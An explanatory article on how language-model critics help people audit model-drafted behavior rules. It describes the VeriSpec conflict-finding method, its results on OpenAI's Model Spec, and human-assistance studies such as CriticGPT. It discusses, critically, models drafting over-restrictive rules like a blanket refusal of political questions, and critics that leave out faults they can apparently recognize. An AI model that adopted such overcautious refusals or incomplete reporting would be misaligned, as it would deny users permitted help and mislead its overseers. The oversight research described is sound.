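# Using language-model critics to help people audit behavior rules that models have drafted

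## How models draft rules from principles, and what reviewers must check

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish documents that set out how those models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The broadest statements in these documents require things like honesty or fairness, and some developers ask the public what the statements should be, as OpenAI does in its collective alignment project. A *source principle* is a broad statement of this kind that the public or an institution has endorsed. Before developers can train or test a model on a principle, someone has to write *sub-rules*, which are specific instructions that apply the principle to a kind of situation. Language models now help draft them. People then have to check that the sub-rules match the principle,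 and because a set can run to hundreds of rules, researchers have begun to use other models to help find the errors.

### Why a principle needs rules

"Be honest" is a good value but not a "complete decision procedure", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Two people who accept it can still disagree about whether an assistant may tell a white lie to spare someone's feelings. The Model Spec says the assistant should be polite but should not tell white lies that work against the user's interest. OpenAI considers a rule usable if one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another will recognize that the answer clearly follows or breaks the rule.

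Training and testing both depend on recognizing when an answer follows a principle, because training rewards some answers over others and testing counts the answers that comply. If the only instruction is "be honest", whoever scores the answers has to decide what honesty requires in each case, and nobody else can see or dispute that decision.

OpenAI accepts that a capable enough model can work out the right behavior from a few broad goals in fields such as mathematics, where success has an objective test. It rejects this for questions of value, where people disagree about the tradeoffs and intelligence does not settle them. Its analogy is a written constitution, which still needs case law. In its own constitution, Anthropic is more cautious about rules. It writes, in passages quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), that rules bring predictability but "can lead to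 poor outcomes when followed rigidly", while judgment can adapt to new situations. Researchers have still turned Anthropic's constitution into several hundred scoring rules.

### How the drafting works

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate the constitution into 329 items, each with a definition of one behavior, a scoring scale, guidance for the grader and its source passage. They checked the list several times for gaps, overlaps and unclear scoring. Language models then scored candidate answers on 89 of the items, and a weighted sum of the scores determined which answers to train on. The items therefore shaped how the trained models behaved. When the researchers raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful and also more harmful.

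A list like this is called a *rubric*. From here on, the word means the simplest kind, a list of criteria for scoring a model's answer, in which a grader marks each criterion as met or not met. Experts can write rubrics by hand, but it takes a lot of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites a medical test for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria to cover 5,000 conversations. The survey gives the prohibitive cost of having experts write rubrics as the direct reason for automated drafting.

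*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's set of 596 test prompts for 225 clauses of its Model Spec, each prompt with a short rubric. Models such as GPT-5 helped write them, and researchers reviewed every prompt and rubric. The team also wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the grader's verdicts under the rubric. When the two differed, the team checked for mistakes in the rubric, the grader's reading of it and the human label, since people also mislabel answers.

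The grader in those tests, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then returned a score from 1 to 7 with a rationale. A *judge* is a model that gives a verdict or score, with or without reasons. A *critic* is a model that writes down specific faults in a text for someone else to check. Given a bad sub-rule, a judge might return a 2, while a critic would write that the sub-rule forbids questions the principle allows. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking belong to the same *model family* (models from one developer that share a lineage), so the same family helped draft the rubrics and applied them.

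Meaning can be lost even before anyone drafts a sub-rule. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) includes a prompt for splitting people's written wishes about AI into separate principles. In its first worked example, a person wants the AI to be respectful, avoid bad language and be careful with sensitive topics, and adds that being polite "really matters". The sample output lists three principles but drops that emphasis. Anyone drafting sub-rules from those principles alone could not tell that politeness was especially important to this person.

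### Four errors in an invented example

*Fidelity* is the degree to which a sub-rule requires what its source principle requires, no more and no less. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should lean toward "providing balanced information on political questions". In an invented example close to that wording, suppose the principle is "give balanced information on political questions", and a model has drafted the following.

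| Invented sub-rule or set | Relation to the principle |
|---|---|
| "When a user asks about a disputed policy, describe the main positions and the best reasons for each, in words their supporters would accept." | Faithful |
| "When a user asks about a disputed policy, explain the position most voters hold and leave out the others." | Contradiction |
| "Refuse every question that touches government policy." | Overreach |
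| A set of only two rules: "Describe rival candidates at similar length" and "Call each party by the name it uses for itself." | Omission |
| "Give every position equal space", alongside "Give each position space in proportion to the evidence for it." | Conflict between sub-rules |

In a *contradiction*, a sub-rule tells the model to do something its source principle rules out. In *overreach*, a sub-rule demands or forbids something the principle does not support. An *omission* is a gap in the set of sub-rules as a whole. Both rules in the fourth row are faithful, and a reviewer could approve each one without noticing that no rule covers disputes over policy.

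A reviewer who reads one rule at a time will also miss a *conflict*. Each rule in the last row is defensible on its own, but no answer can follow both when the evidence favors one side of a question. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, found real cases in the Model Spec. One rule is that the model should leave alone any part of a text that the user did not ask to change, and another is that code should run. If a user asks the model only to add comments to broken code and to return nothing but code, the model must either leave the error in or make a change the user did not request. The researchers extracted 405 rules, which make more than 80,000 pairs, far too many for a person to compare one by one.

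### Why overreach is hard to see

The fault in the refusal rule shows only when a reviewer compares it with the principle, under which the model should *give* information. On its own the rule sounds prudent, because a model that never discusses a policy can't give a slanted account of it. Xie and colleagues split a rule into a precondition (when the rule applies) and a postcondition (what the model must then do), which helps to locate the problem. Here the precondition, "touches government policy", is so wide that it covers a question about how to renew a passport, and the postcondition, refusal, is too strong because it blocks the balanced answer the principle calls for. Developers who measure political bias count such refusals against a model. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists refusal without a valid justification as one of five forms of bias, and refusals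 are also one of Anthropic's three criteria.

Ordinary quality checks can miss a rule that goes further than its source. Gaebler and colleagues set four requirements for their items: the list should cover the behaviors that matter, each item should capture a single behavior, a higher score should always mean more of that behavior, and a grader should be able to score it consistently. The refusal rule could meet all four, because refusing is one behavior and easy to score. None of them limits an item to what its source supports, though reviewers can at least compare each item with the passage attached to it. The rubric-repair prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) is more explicit, with an instruction to cover the important requirements "without adding unsupported obligations".

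Models seem prone to adding unnecessary obligations. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by models and by human experts, and classed 13.7% of the models' criteria as strict but of little necessity, against 8.4% of the experts'. In one example, a user asked for a program that would translate database queries from one language to another in all cases, which is not realistic. The expert's rubric required the answer to say so. The model's rubric left this out and required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned.

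Training a model to write more useful rubrics may not stop it from demanding too much. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) checked 80 rubrics that a model wrote before such training and 80 that it wrote afterwards. Rubrics with no error rose from 28 to 42, and those that missed a key requirement fell from 17 to 8, but those that demanded too much rose from 10 to 15. That increase could be chance, but the suggested cause is plausible: the training favored criteria that separate a better answer from a worse one, and an extra demand can do that whether or not the user wanted it. Each of these rubrics applies to a single user request. A broad principle gives reviewers less detail to check a rule against, so excessive demands are probably harder to catch in rules drafted from principles.

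### Why fidelity often has no answer key

"Balanced" can mean equal space for each side or space in proportion to the evidence, and the principle does not specify which. Developers who have had to choose have made different choices. OpenAI counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid offering unsolicited opinions, but does not include this in its scoring. Its three criteria are equal depth for both sides, acknowledgment of opposing views, and refusals. Anthropic says that no agreed definition of political bias exists.

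Graders who agree on the criteria can still apply them differently. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 grade pairs of answers for even-handedness, the two models agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The higher agreement does not make the models more correct. When they disagreed, Claude seems to have given more weight to equal substance and presentation, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. These graders were scoring answers, but a reviewer who asks whether a sub-rule captures "balanced" has to interpret the same word.

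This affects how far one can trust the measurements. Zhang and colleagues treat a model's criterion as unsupported if it matches nothing in the expert rubric. They found that 54% to 76% of the criteria from five drafting methods were unsupported, and that the methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. Some of the unmatched criteria may be fair readings that the experts happened not to choose. The experts' rubrics did reflect people's preferences, though. One model judge picked the answer people preferred 85% of the time when it used those rubrics, up from 58% with rubrics it had written itself. So a reviewer has to notice errors such as the refusal rule, which is wrong on any reading of "balanced", and also see that somebody settles open choices, such as whether to give equal or proportionate space.

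### Counting the errors a check finds

Reviewers can use two numbers to measure how well a check does on the plain errors. *Detection rate* is the share of real errors that a reviewer, a critic or a team finds. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real. Suppose a model has drafted 40 sub-rules, and 10 of them contain one error each. A critic reports 12 errors, of which 6 are real. Its detection rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and its precision is 6 out of 12, or 50%. A critic that flagged all 40 rules would have a detection rate of 100% but a precision of 25%, and the reviewer would still have to check every rule.

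In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) damaged expert-written rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It caught every rubric that graded the wrong objective, but its precision for this fault was 0.33, meaning that two out of three rubrics it reported as having the fault had a different one or none. It recognized undamaged rubrics as sound only 18% of the time.

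Planting the errors made it possible to calculate the detection rate. Xie and colleagues ran their system on a real document, the Model Spec, and could confirm five of the 13 inconsistencies it reported, a precision of 38.5%. Nobody knows how many inconsistencies that document contains, so the share those five represent is unknown.

### Three positions on who should check

People disagree about how to organize the checking, though one person could hold all three of the following views.

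Supporters of critic models expect reviewers to find more errors with a model's help than by reading alone. The critic flags a likely error, and the reviewer decides whether it is real.

Some people object to *same-family checking*, in which a model checks text drafted by itself or by another model of its family. They worry that the checker will repeat the drafter's misreading or judge the draft too leniently because of self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other models.

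Others care most that people keep control of the final wording, whichever model drafts or checks it. They think that choosing between two faithful readings of a principle is a choice of values, which should be made by the people on whose behalf the principle was written.

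## How a model critic audits a set of rules, step by step

Asking a model to read a long set of rules and list the contradictions does not work very well. Xie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, OpenAI's entire Model Spec in a single prompt and asked it for inconsistencies. Over five attempts it reported 16, all of them false alarms. The same model did better inside VeriSpec, a system that produced 13 reports on that document, including five real conflicts. VeriSpec sorts the rules so the model compares those most likely to conflict, and it requires the model to argue for each conflict before reporting it.

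VeriSpec checks for conflicts between rules, which are only one type of error that a reviewer of drafted sub-rules has to find. Its method is still worth going through in detail because the researchers tested what happens when they leave steps out, and because much of it can be adapted to check a rule against its source principle.

### Splitting the document into rules

Engineers sometimes check requirements for contradictions by translating them into a formal language that a program can search. Xie and colleagues decided against this because the Model Spec relies on the differences between "may", "should" and "must", and on defaults and exceptions, which formal languages tend to oversimplify. They kept the rules in ordinary English and had a language model reason about them. They also worked only from the text of the rules, whereas Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for faulty rules by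 finding questions on which models behave differently (*Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, 2025).

The researchers first had to decide what counts as a rule. A statement qualified if it specified how the assistant could or should behave in some situation and was specific enough for someone to judge whether the assistant had complied. "The assistant may refuse" qualifies because it grants a permission, whereas "The assistant may encounter errors" only describes something that could happen. The Model Spec already had 279 labels, most of them on what OpenAI calls "load-bearing" clauses, but many instructions had none. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add another 126, for a total of 405.

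VeriSpec records the same kinds of information about every rule. Its record for the Model Spec's rule about editing user-supplied text looks roughly like this.

| What VeriSpec records | Symbol | For the rule about editing text |
|---|---|---|
| Source: the label on the original passage | t | The label on a sentence in the section "Avoid overstepping" |
| Authority level: the rule's rank | A | User |
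| Precondition: when the rule applies | P | Someone asks the assistant to transform a text |
| Postcondition: what the assistant must then do | Q | Leave alone whatever the user or developer did not ask it to change |
| Context: anything else in the document that a reader needs to interpret the rule | C | Guidance for cases where another program will read the output |

The source label lets a reviewer check the original wording if the summary of a rule looks wrong. The context is there because the Model Spec often states a rule in one place and gives an exception or worked example in another.

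VeriSpec looks for conflicts only between rules at the same authority level, because when rules at different levels conflict, the higher one takes precedence. OpenAI ranks instructions, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user or guideline. Nobody can override a root rule, but context can override a guideline. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives the example of a user whose request that the model speak like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

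### Grouping the rules that might clash

Most of the 81,810 possible pairs of rules are unrelated, so VeriSpec groups the rules by topic. It doesn't use the document's own sections because two rules can conflict even if they are far apart in the document.

Three separate runs of a model proposed topics, each with a yes-or-no test for whether a rule belongs. Two more runs applied the tests to a sample of 40 rules. Their answers differed too often on one test, so the researchers revised it, and Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) rose from 0.48 to 0.925. The final list has 45 topics, including one on balance and taking sides and another on how faithfully the assistant transforms a text. Of the rules, 162 belong to several topics. Another 21 fitted no topic clearly and went into the nearest one.

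To check whether the topics were meaningful, the researchers hid the document's cross-references while the model proposed topics. Pairs of rules linked by a cross-reference shared a topic about seven times as often as random pairs did.

Sorting by both topic and authority level produced 113 groups, many with only one or two rules. VeriSpec merged the small ones with related groups and ended with 32, each containing between 5 and 26 rules. A typical group of 16 rules has 120 pairs, few enough for the model to consider in one request with all the context attached. However, the model never compares two rules that share no group, so it can miss unusual conflicts.

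Some independent evidence supports grouping the rules first. *Combining Established and Emerging Techniques to Detect Inconsistencies in Requirements* (2025) describes a similar approach, applied to a large security requirements document in which the researchers had planted inconsistencies. Clustering related requirements made a language model's reports more precise.

### What the model has to prove

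For each group, the model receives the rules and their context. It may report a pair of rules only if it can describe a concrete situation in which both apply, argue that no answer could satisfy both, and explain why the context does not resolve the conflict. Xie and colleagues call this situation a witness.

These demands follow from their definition of an inconsistency. Take two different rules, numbered 1 and 2, and write C₁₂ for their combined context. The rules are inconsistent if:

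∃s : A₁ = A₂ ∧ P₁(s, C₁₂) ∧ P₂(s, C₁₂) ∧ UNSAT(Q₁(s, C₁₂), Q₂(s, C₁₂))

The symbol ∃s means "there is a possible situation s", and ∧ means "and". UNSAT means that no behavior by the assistant can meet both requirements. In words, two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if there is at least one realistic situation where both apply and the assistant can't obey both, even after a reader has taken the context into account. This is true even if the rules agree in thousands of ordinary conversations.

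A language model judges each term in the formula by reading, not by calculation. The reviewer gets an argument in a fixed form, and any step of it can be wrong. The fixed form makes errors easier to find, because the reviewer can ask whether the situation is realistic, whether each rule really covers it, whether some third answer would satisfy both rules, and whether the document contains an exception.

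When the model read the whole document at once, it repeatedly raised false alarms because it missed exceptions. In one case it reported that a permission to transform text conflicted with the bans on certain content. The permission explicitly covers text that those bans would otherwise prohibit, so there was no conflict.

### A conflict over broken code

In the clearest of the five confirmed cases, two rules clash over adding comments to broken code, and the clash depends on their exact wording. Under one rule, the assistant "should not change any aspects of the text" that nobody asked it to change, and under the other, code that someone intends to use "should typically be executable with no syntax errors".

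Suppose a developer sends a short Python function that won't run because it is missing a colon. The developer asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only the code, because another program will read the output. Both rules apply, and the model breaks one of them whether it adds the colon or leaves it out.

The model's other options don't work either. In a chat, it could leave the code alone and mention the problem in its reply, but under the Model Spec it should not add commentary when a program will consume the output. It could mention the missing colon in one of the requested comments, which would be useful to the developer, but the code still would not run. Refusing would technically break neither rule, but it would leave the developer with nothing, and OpenAI wants the model to proceed with such requests even when they are somewhat ambiguous.

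The context check is difficult because a similar example in the 2025 version of the Model Spec doesn't settle whether to leave the code alone. In that example, a developer asks for type labels on a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug that makes it return zero whenever all the numbers are positive, and OpenAI marks the answer that leaves the bug in place as correct. But the buggy function still runs, so the example doesn't test the rule about executable code.

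According to the report, the Model Spec does not specify which rule takes precedence here, and the human reviewers confirmed the conflict. If the word "typically" in the code rule leaves room for exceptions, a model that returns the broken code has arguably obeyed both rules. Even then, the Model Spec has a gap that could be closed by adding one sentence.

Xie and colleagues describe four other confirmed conflicts:

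- Local law may require the assistant to leave something out and also forbid it to admit the omission, while another rule requires it to tell the user about omissions made for legal reasons.
- A user asks for a fictional monologue in favor of slavery. One rule requires a clear statement that slavery is wrong, and another tells the assistant to help with creative work without imposing such a view.
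- A developer wants only the translation of a sentence that calls Canberra the capital of New Zealand. Pointing out the mistake breaks the rule against commenting, and staying silent breaks a rule about false premises.
- A parent describes putting a child at risk, then asks the assistant to say "I'm not a bad mom". One rule permits polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery.

The case of the parent does not clearly meet the researchers' own definition. A permission does not oblige the assistant to act, so withholding the reassurance breaks neither rule. The two passages still favor different responses, and the people who maintain the document would presumably want to know that. But a stricter reviewer might have confirmed four conflicts instead of five.

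### How much each step helped

Two reviewers independently examined every report and discussed any they disagreed on. The researchers applied the same procedure to five simpler methods, each of which used Claude Opus 5 and was run five times.

| Method | Reports | Confirmed | Precision | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
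| Text of each section, with burden of proof | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules grouped by section, with burden of proof | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| Extracted rules grouped by topic, no burden of proof | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec: grouped by topic, with burden of proof | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

The burden of proof made the largest difference to precision. When the model checked the same groups of rules without having to supply a witness and the two arguments, it made 221 reports, of which three were real. The cost column doesn't show the full effect, because it covers only the models and not reviewers' time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each report, 221 reports take about 37 hours and 13 take just over two.

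VeriSpec confirmed five real conflicts, compared with three for the looser version. That gap is too small to show that VeriSpec's stricter burden of proof helps a model find conflicts, but there is no sign here that it makes the model reject real conflicts along with false ones.

Grouping by topic seems to matter for a different reason. Both methods that followed the document's sections found only the conflict over legal omissions, whose two rules are in the same section, and missed the code conflict, whose rules are in different sections.

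With only 13 reports, VeriSpec's underlying precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 65%. It may also have missed some problems. Five passes over 32 groups (160 requests) produced 17 reports, or 13 after removing duplicates, so at least nine of the 13 turned up only once. Xie and colleagues describe the count as having leveled off by the fifth pass, but when most findings appear only once, a sixth pass might well produce new ones. Anyone using this method should run it several times.

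All five confirmed conflicts were between system-level or user-level rules, although the critic also reported some at the root and guideline levels. The 2025 Model Spec tells the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict, and it lets context override guidelines. If the audited version kept those provisions, it already had a way to settle many clashes at those two levels, which may be why none were confirmed there.

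The researchers sent the five conflicts to the Model Spec's maintainers, who responded positively and began internal discussions. The audited text dates from August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a clarification about false premises among that day's changes, and one of the five conflicts involves a rule about false premises. It is unclear whether the edit caused that conflict, but new wording can easily clash with an old rule.

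OpenAI has since revised the document again, reorganizing the guidance around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 29, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged" but some sections gone. Someone would have to repeat the audit to find out which of the five conflicts remain.

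### Why fidelity needs a different check

A set of sub-rules can pass VeriSpec's test and still misstate its principle. If a model drafts 40 rules that all require an assistant to avoid politics, the rules will not conflict with each other, even if the principle requires the assistant to give balanced information.

VeriSpec skips pairs of rules with unequal rank because the higher rule wins. A principle normally outranks the sub-rules drawn from it, so VeriSpec would not compare the two, as a fidelity check requires. Skipping these pairs makes sense for a model that takes the whole document into account when it answers. It is less reassuring when a developer trains a model on scores from a rubric, because the grader may apply the sub-rule without looking at the principle.

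The study also can't provide a detection rate, because that would require a set of rules with planted errors, like the security requirements. It doesn't test same-family checking either, since an Anthropic model examined a document published by OpenAI. The study mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced similar findings at higher cost, but it did not have one model draft rules and then compare checkers from that model's family and another.

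### Checking a sub-rule against its principle

The steps below adapt VeriSpec's method to check fidelity. Xie and colleagues did not propose this version, and its accuracy is unknown. The adapted method keeps the division into preconditions and postconditions, the concrete situation and the context check, but the critic compares each sub-rule with the principle it came from.

The critic begins by quoting the words of the principle that support the sub-rule's precondition and, separately, those that support its postcondition. It treats them separately because a rule can apply to the right situations but require the wrong thing, or the reverse. If it finds no supporting words for one part, it reports possible overreach.

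Almost every useful sub-rule forbids some answers that the principle would allow, so forbidding them is not enough to count as overreach. For example, "Describe rival candidates at similar length" rules out some answers that a fair reader would call balanced, but it is a reasonable way to make the principle specific. The critic therefore has to show what the sub-rule is based on, and a person has to decide whether that is enough.

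Next, the critic looks for a case where following the sub-rule breaks the principle. VeriSpec's definition needs only a small change. Write P and Q for the sub-rule's precondition and postcondition, R for what the principle requires, and C for the context of both. The sub-rule breaks its principle if:

∃s : P(s, C) ∧ UNSAT(Q(s, C), R(s, C))

A sub-rule conflicts with a principle if, in some situation where the sub-rule applies, the assistant cannot both obey it and do what the principle requires. The condition about equal authority no longer applies. As in VeriSpec, the critic must also explain why no exception or example in the source resolves the conflict.

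Finally, the critic lists the parts of the principle that no sub-rule covers. It must see the whole set to do this. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a similar system for Greek laws, in which a model extracts a minister's promises from a speech and then checks each one against the law that parliament passed.

Two limits of that system would cause problems in an audit of sub-rules. It extracts exactly three promises from each speech, so a fourth would go unchecked. It also gives the model only the first 15,000 characters of the law, so a promise kept in a later article could look broken. A critic should therefore list every part of the principle it can find and see all the sub-rules before it calls any part missing.

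VeriSpec's original test still works for conflicts between sub-rules. The new comparisons, between each sub-rule and its own principle, add little to the cost. A set of 405 sub-rules needs only 405 of them, compared with 81,810 to check every pair of sub-rules. VeriSpec's requests cost about 35 cents each on average, so one pass at that price would cost roughly $140. The comparisons require a record of which principle each sub-rule came from, which drafters can easily keep as they work but may struggle to reconstruct later.

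### The report a reviewer would receive

For the invented refusal rule, a critic's report might look like this.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source principle | "Give balanced information on political questions." |
| Sub-rule | "Refuse every question that touches government policy." |
| Support for when the rule applies | "political questions". This covers only part of the rule. Asking how to renew a passport touches government policy but is not a political question. |
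| Support for what the model must do | None. The principle tells the model to "give" information and does not mention refusing. |
| Case where following the rule breaks the principle | A user asks for the main arguments for and against a carbon tax. Under the rule, the model refuses. Under the principle, it should set out both sides fairly. |
| Does the context resolve this? | No. The principle has no exception for disputed policies. |
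| Suspected error | Overreach |
| Question for the reviewer | Should the model refuse any political questions at all? If so, which ones? |

A reviewer can verify this in a minute or two without trusting the critic's judgment. Before a person reads the report, an ordinary text search can check whether the quoted words appear in the principle. The reviewer then has to decide whether those words support the rule and whether the carbon tax case is fair. The label is debatable, since a rule that blocks the required answer also contradicts the principle, but the reviewer would reject or rewrite the rule either way.

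The report on omissions would cover the whole set. For the invented set of two rules about candidates and party names, the critic might write that neither rule covers policy disputes, ballot measures or arguments about a country's history. The principle mentions none of these, so the critic has to infer what "political questions" includes. If it misses a category, the gap will not appear in the report, so a reviewer would benefit from writing their own list.

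The same check will produce false alarms on good rules. The faithful sub-rule in the invented example requires the model to describe each position "in words their supporters would accept". The principle doesn't mention supporters, so a strict critic would flag the phrase, and a sensible reviewer would keep it as a fair way to spell out "balanced". This will happen more often with shorter principles. Developers could reduce these false alarms by letting the critic report a rule only when it has found a case where the rule breaks the principle. But the critic would then miss rules that only add a pointless demand, such as one that requires every answer to begin with a history of the dispute.

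Sometimes the critic should report a choice between readings instead of an error. The sub-rule "give every position equal space" is one fair reading of "balanced", and giving each position space in proportion to the evidence is another. If a user who is about to vote on a carbon tax asks whether human activity is warming the climate, the two readings lead to very different answers. The critic should describe the choice, show what each reading would do in that case, and leave the decision to a person.

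A more detailed source leaves fewer such choices. Under the 2025 Model Spec, an assistant presenting different positions should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". The equal-space rule plainly contradicts this, and the critic could quote the passage to show it. The assistant should also never avoid a topic solely because it is controversial, which would make the case against the refusal rule even stronger. The Model Spec still leaves open how to weigh acceptance against evidence when a position is popular but poorly supported.

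A critic could also propose a correction. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which a model traces a problem to a section of a written constitution, diagnoses the ambiguity and drafts a patch for a person to review. For the refusal rule, the patch might be "When a user asks about a disputed policy, set out the main positions fairly." That saves the reviewer some writing, but the new sentence is also a model-drafted sub-rule and needs the same check as the one it replaces.

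## The case for critics: reviewers with a model's help find more errors

People often miss errors in text that reads well. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to list the faults in short summaries, some of which contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they also saw a model's criticisms. Model-drafted sub-rules pose a similar problem, because a faulty one can sound sensible, as the refusal rule does.

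Suppose the principle is "be honest" and a model drafts the sub-rule "Tell users about every factual error in any text they share." To find the fault, a reviewer working alone has to imagine situations where the rule applies until one looks wrong, and it is hard to know when to stop. A critic might point out that a user who asks for a translation of a letter from their late grandfather would also get a list of his factual errors. The reviewer then only has to decide whether honesty requires that.

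A critic can be useful without being right every time. Checking a false report takes a reviewer a few minutes, whereas a bad rule that nobody notices can affect every answer a developer trains on. But if the critic misses a bad rule, the reviewer has to find the fault by reading the rules.

### Is it easier to confirm a fault than to find one?

Saunders and colleagues compare the argument to an idea in computer science. If a computer can solve a problem quickly, it can also check a solution quickly, but most researchers believe that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. No theorem extends this to prose, and they expect exceptions. For example, a criticism of a climate plan may depend on an economic forecast that is as hard to assess as the plan.

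Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the idea on 32 graduates with multiple-choice exam questions. Participants answered some questions directly. For others, they first read two people's answers and reasoning, and sometimes also two critiques of those answers. On Chinese reading comprehension, accuracy rose from 72% for direct answers to 79% with answers to compare and 84% when participants also read critiques. The average time fell from about 18 minutes to 14 and then 10.

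Part of that gain comes from pooling several people's work. When the researchers combined enough votes from the middle stage to match the total effort, accuracy on the same questions was also 84%. On mathematics, judging critiques was still more accurate than voting, at 91% to 87%. The time saved may matter more for an audit, since a reviewer's hours are more expensive than a model's critiques.

The results were mixed when models wrote the answers and critiques. On an English reading test, people scored 34% alone. They scored 59% when they saw answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% when they also saw its critiques. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B, they scored 67% when they saw only its answers and 64% when they also saw its critiques, a difference too small to mean much.

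Models that check their own work provide further evidence. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They agreed with human annotators more often than they would have by approving every step, which means they rejected more bad steps than good ones.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to summarize an aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. Reviewers then looked for faults in summaries written by the model, honest summaries written by people, and summaries in which a person had hidden a flaw. Six reviewers worked on each question, with one helped by the model and one unhelped for each kind of summary. Those with help saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, sorted by the model's prediction of how helpful each would be, and could adopt or edit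 them.

Reviewers with a model's help reported about 50% more faults than reviewers without it. They might have accepted bad criticisms from the model, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each fault reported in those summaries was valid.

| Result | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
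| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model summaries in which reviewers found any fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

With a model's help, reviewers' detection rate for planted flaws rose by 18 points, about two and a half times its standard error, and precision hardly changed. Reviewers took slightly longer, mostly because they had more flaws to write down. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though they also found more major and critical ones.

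Assisted reviewers took most of the faults they reported straight from the model, and they edited only 15% of the criticisms they adopted. They adopted about as many criticisms as unassisted reviewers wrote, which implies that they wrote only about half as many of their own. The model had probably already listed some of the criticisms they would otherwise have written. But a reviewer who starts from a critic's report may also search less widely for faults.

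OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that the critic left out some faults that the model could apparently recognize, which it describes as problems that models "can't or don't articulate". To test this, the researchers first chose the better of two summaries using the model's estimate of how likely each was to contain a flaw. They then chose again by having the model write a criticism of each summary and people rate how serious the fault was. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries than choosing by the criticisms, and the gap was about the same in larger models.

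Part of the gap may have a less worrying explanation. A model could recognize the style of a careless writer and guess that the summary was poor without noticing any particular mistake. The gap also depended on the task, and the written criticisms did better than the estimates when the task was adding large numbers. In an audit, a developer could ask for both a score and a written report, then have a person look closely at any sub-rule that scored badly but had no reported fault.

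### CriticGPT and bugs in code

OpenAI returned to the idea two years later, using code written by ChatGPT. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a critic trained to attach comments to faulty passages of code.

Contractors took code from ChatGPT, inserted a bug and described it as if they had just found it. They compared several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a critique. They then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. When the researchers left the altered code out of training, the critics did much worse. The researchers suspect that contractors' judgments were less consistent when there was no known bug to look for.

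The team also tested CriticGPT on natural errors, which contractors had found earlier in code that ChatGPT had written. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier to catch. For each pair of critiques of this code, contractors chose the one they preferred.

| First critique | Second critique | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone | Person alone | 62.8% |
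| Person with CriticGPT | Person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT alone | ChatGPT alone | 62.7% |

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's about 63% of the time, and to those of an unassisted person equally often. The 63% in OpenAI's announcement refers to the comparison with ChatGPT. None of these percentages is a detection rate, because people may prefer a critique for its clarity or its lack of petty complaints.

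The researchers therefore also asked whether each critique covered all the serious problems and whether it invented any. People with CriticGPT's help wrote much more complete critiques than people working alone, but their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. These human-CriticGPT teams reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone, though more than people working alone.

This suggests that, in an audit of sub-rules, a reviewer who only works through the critic's list will remove false reports but is unlikely to find many faults the critic missed. To find those, the reviewer would have to read some of the sub-rules independently, perhaps before seeing the list.

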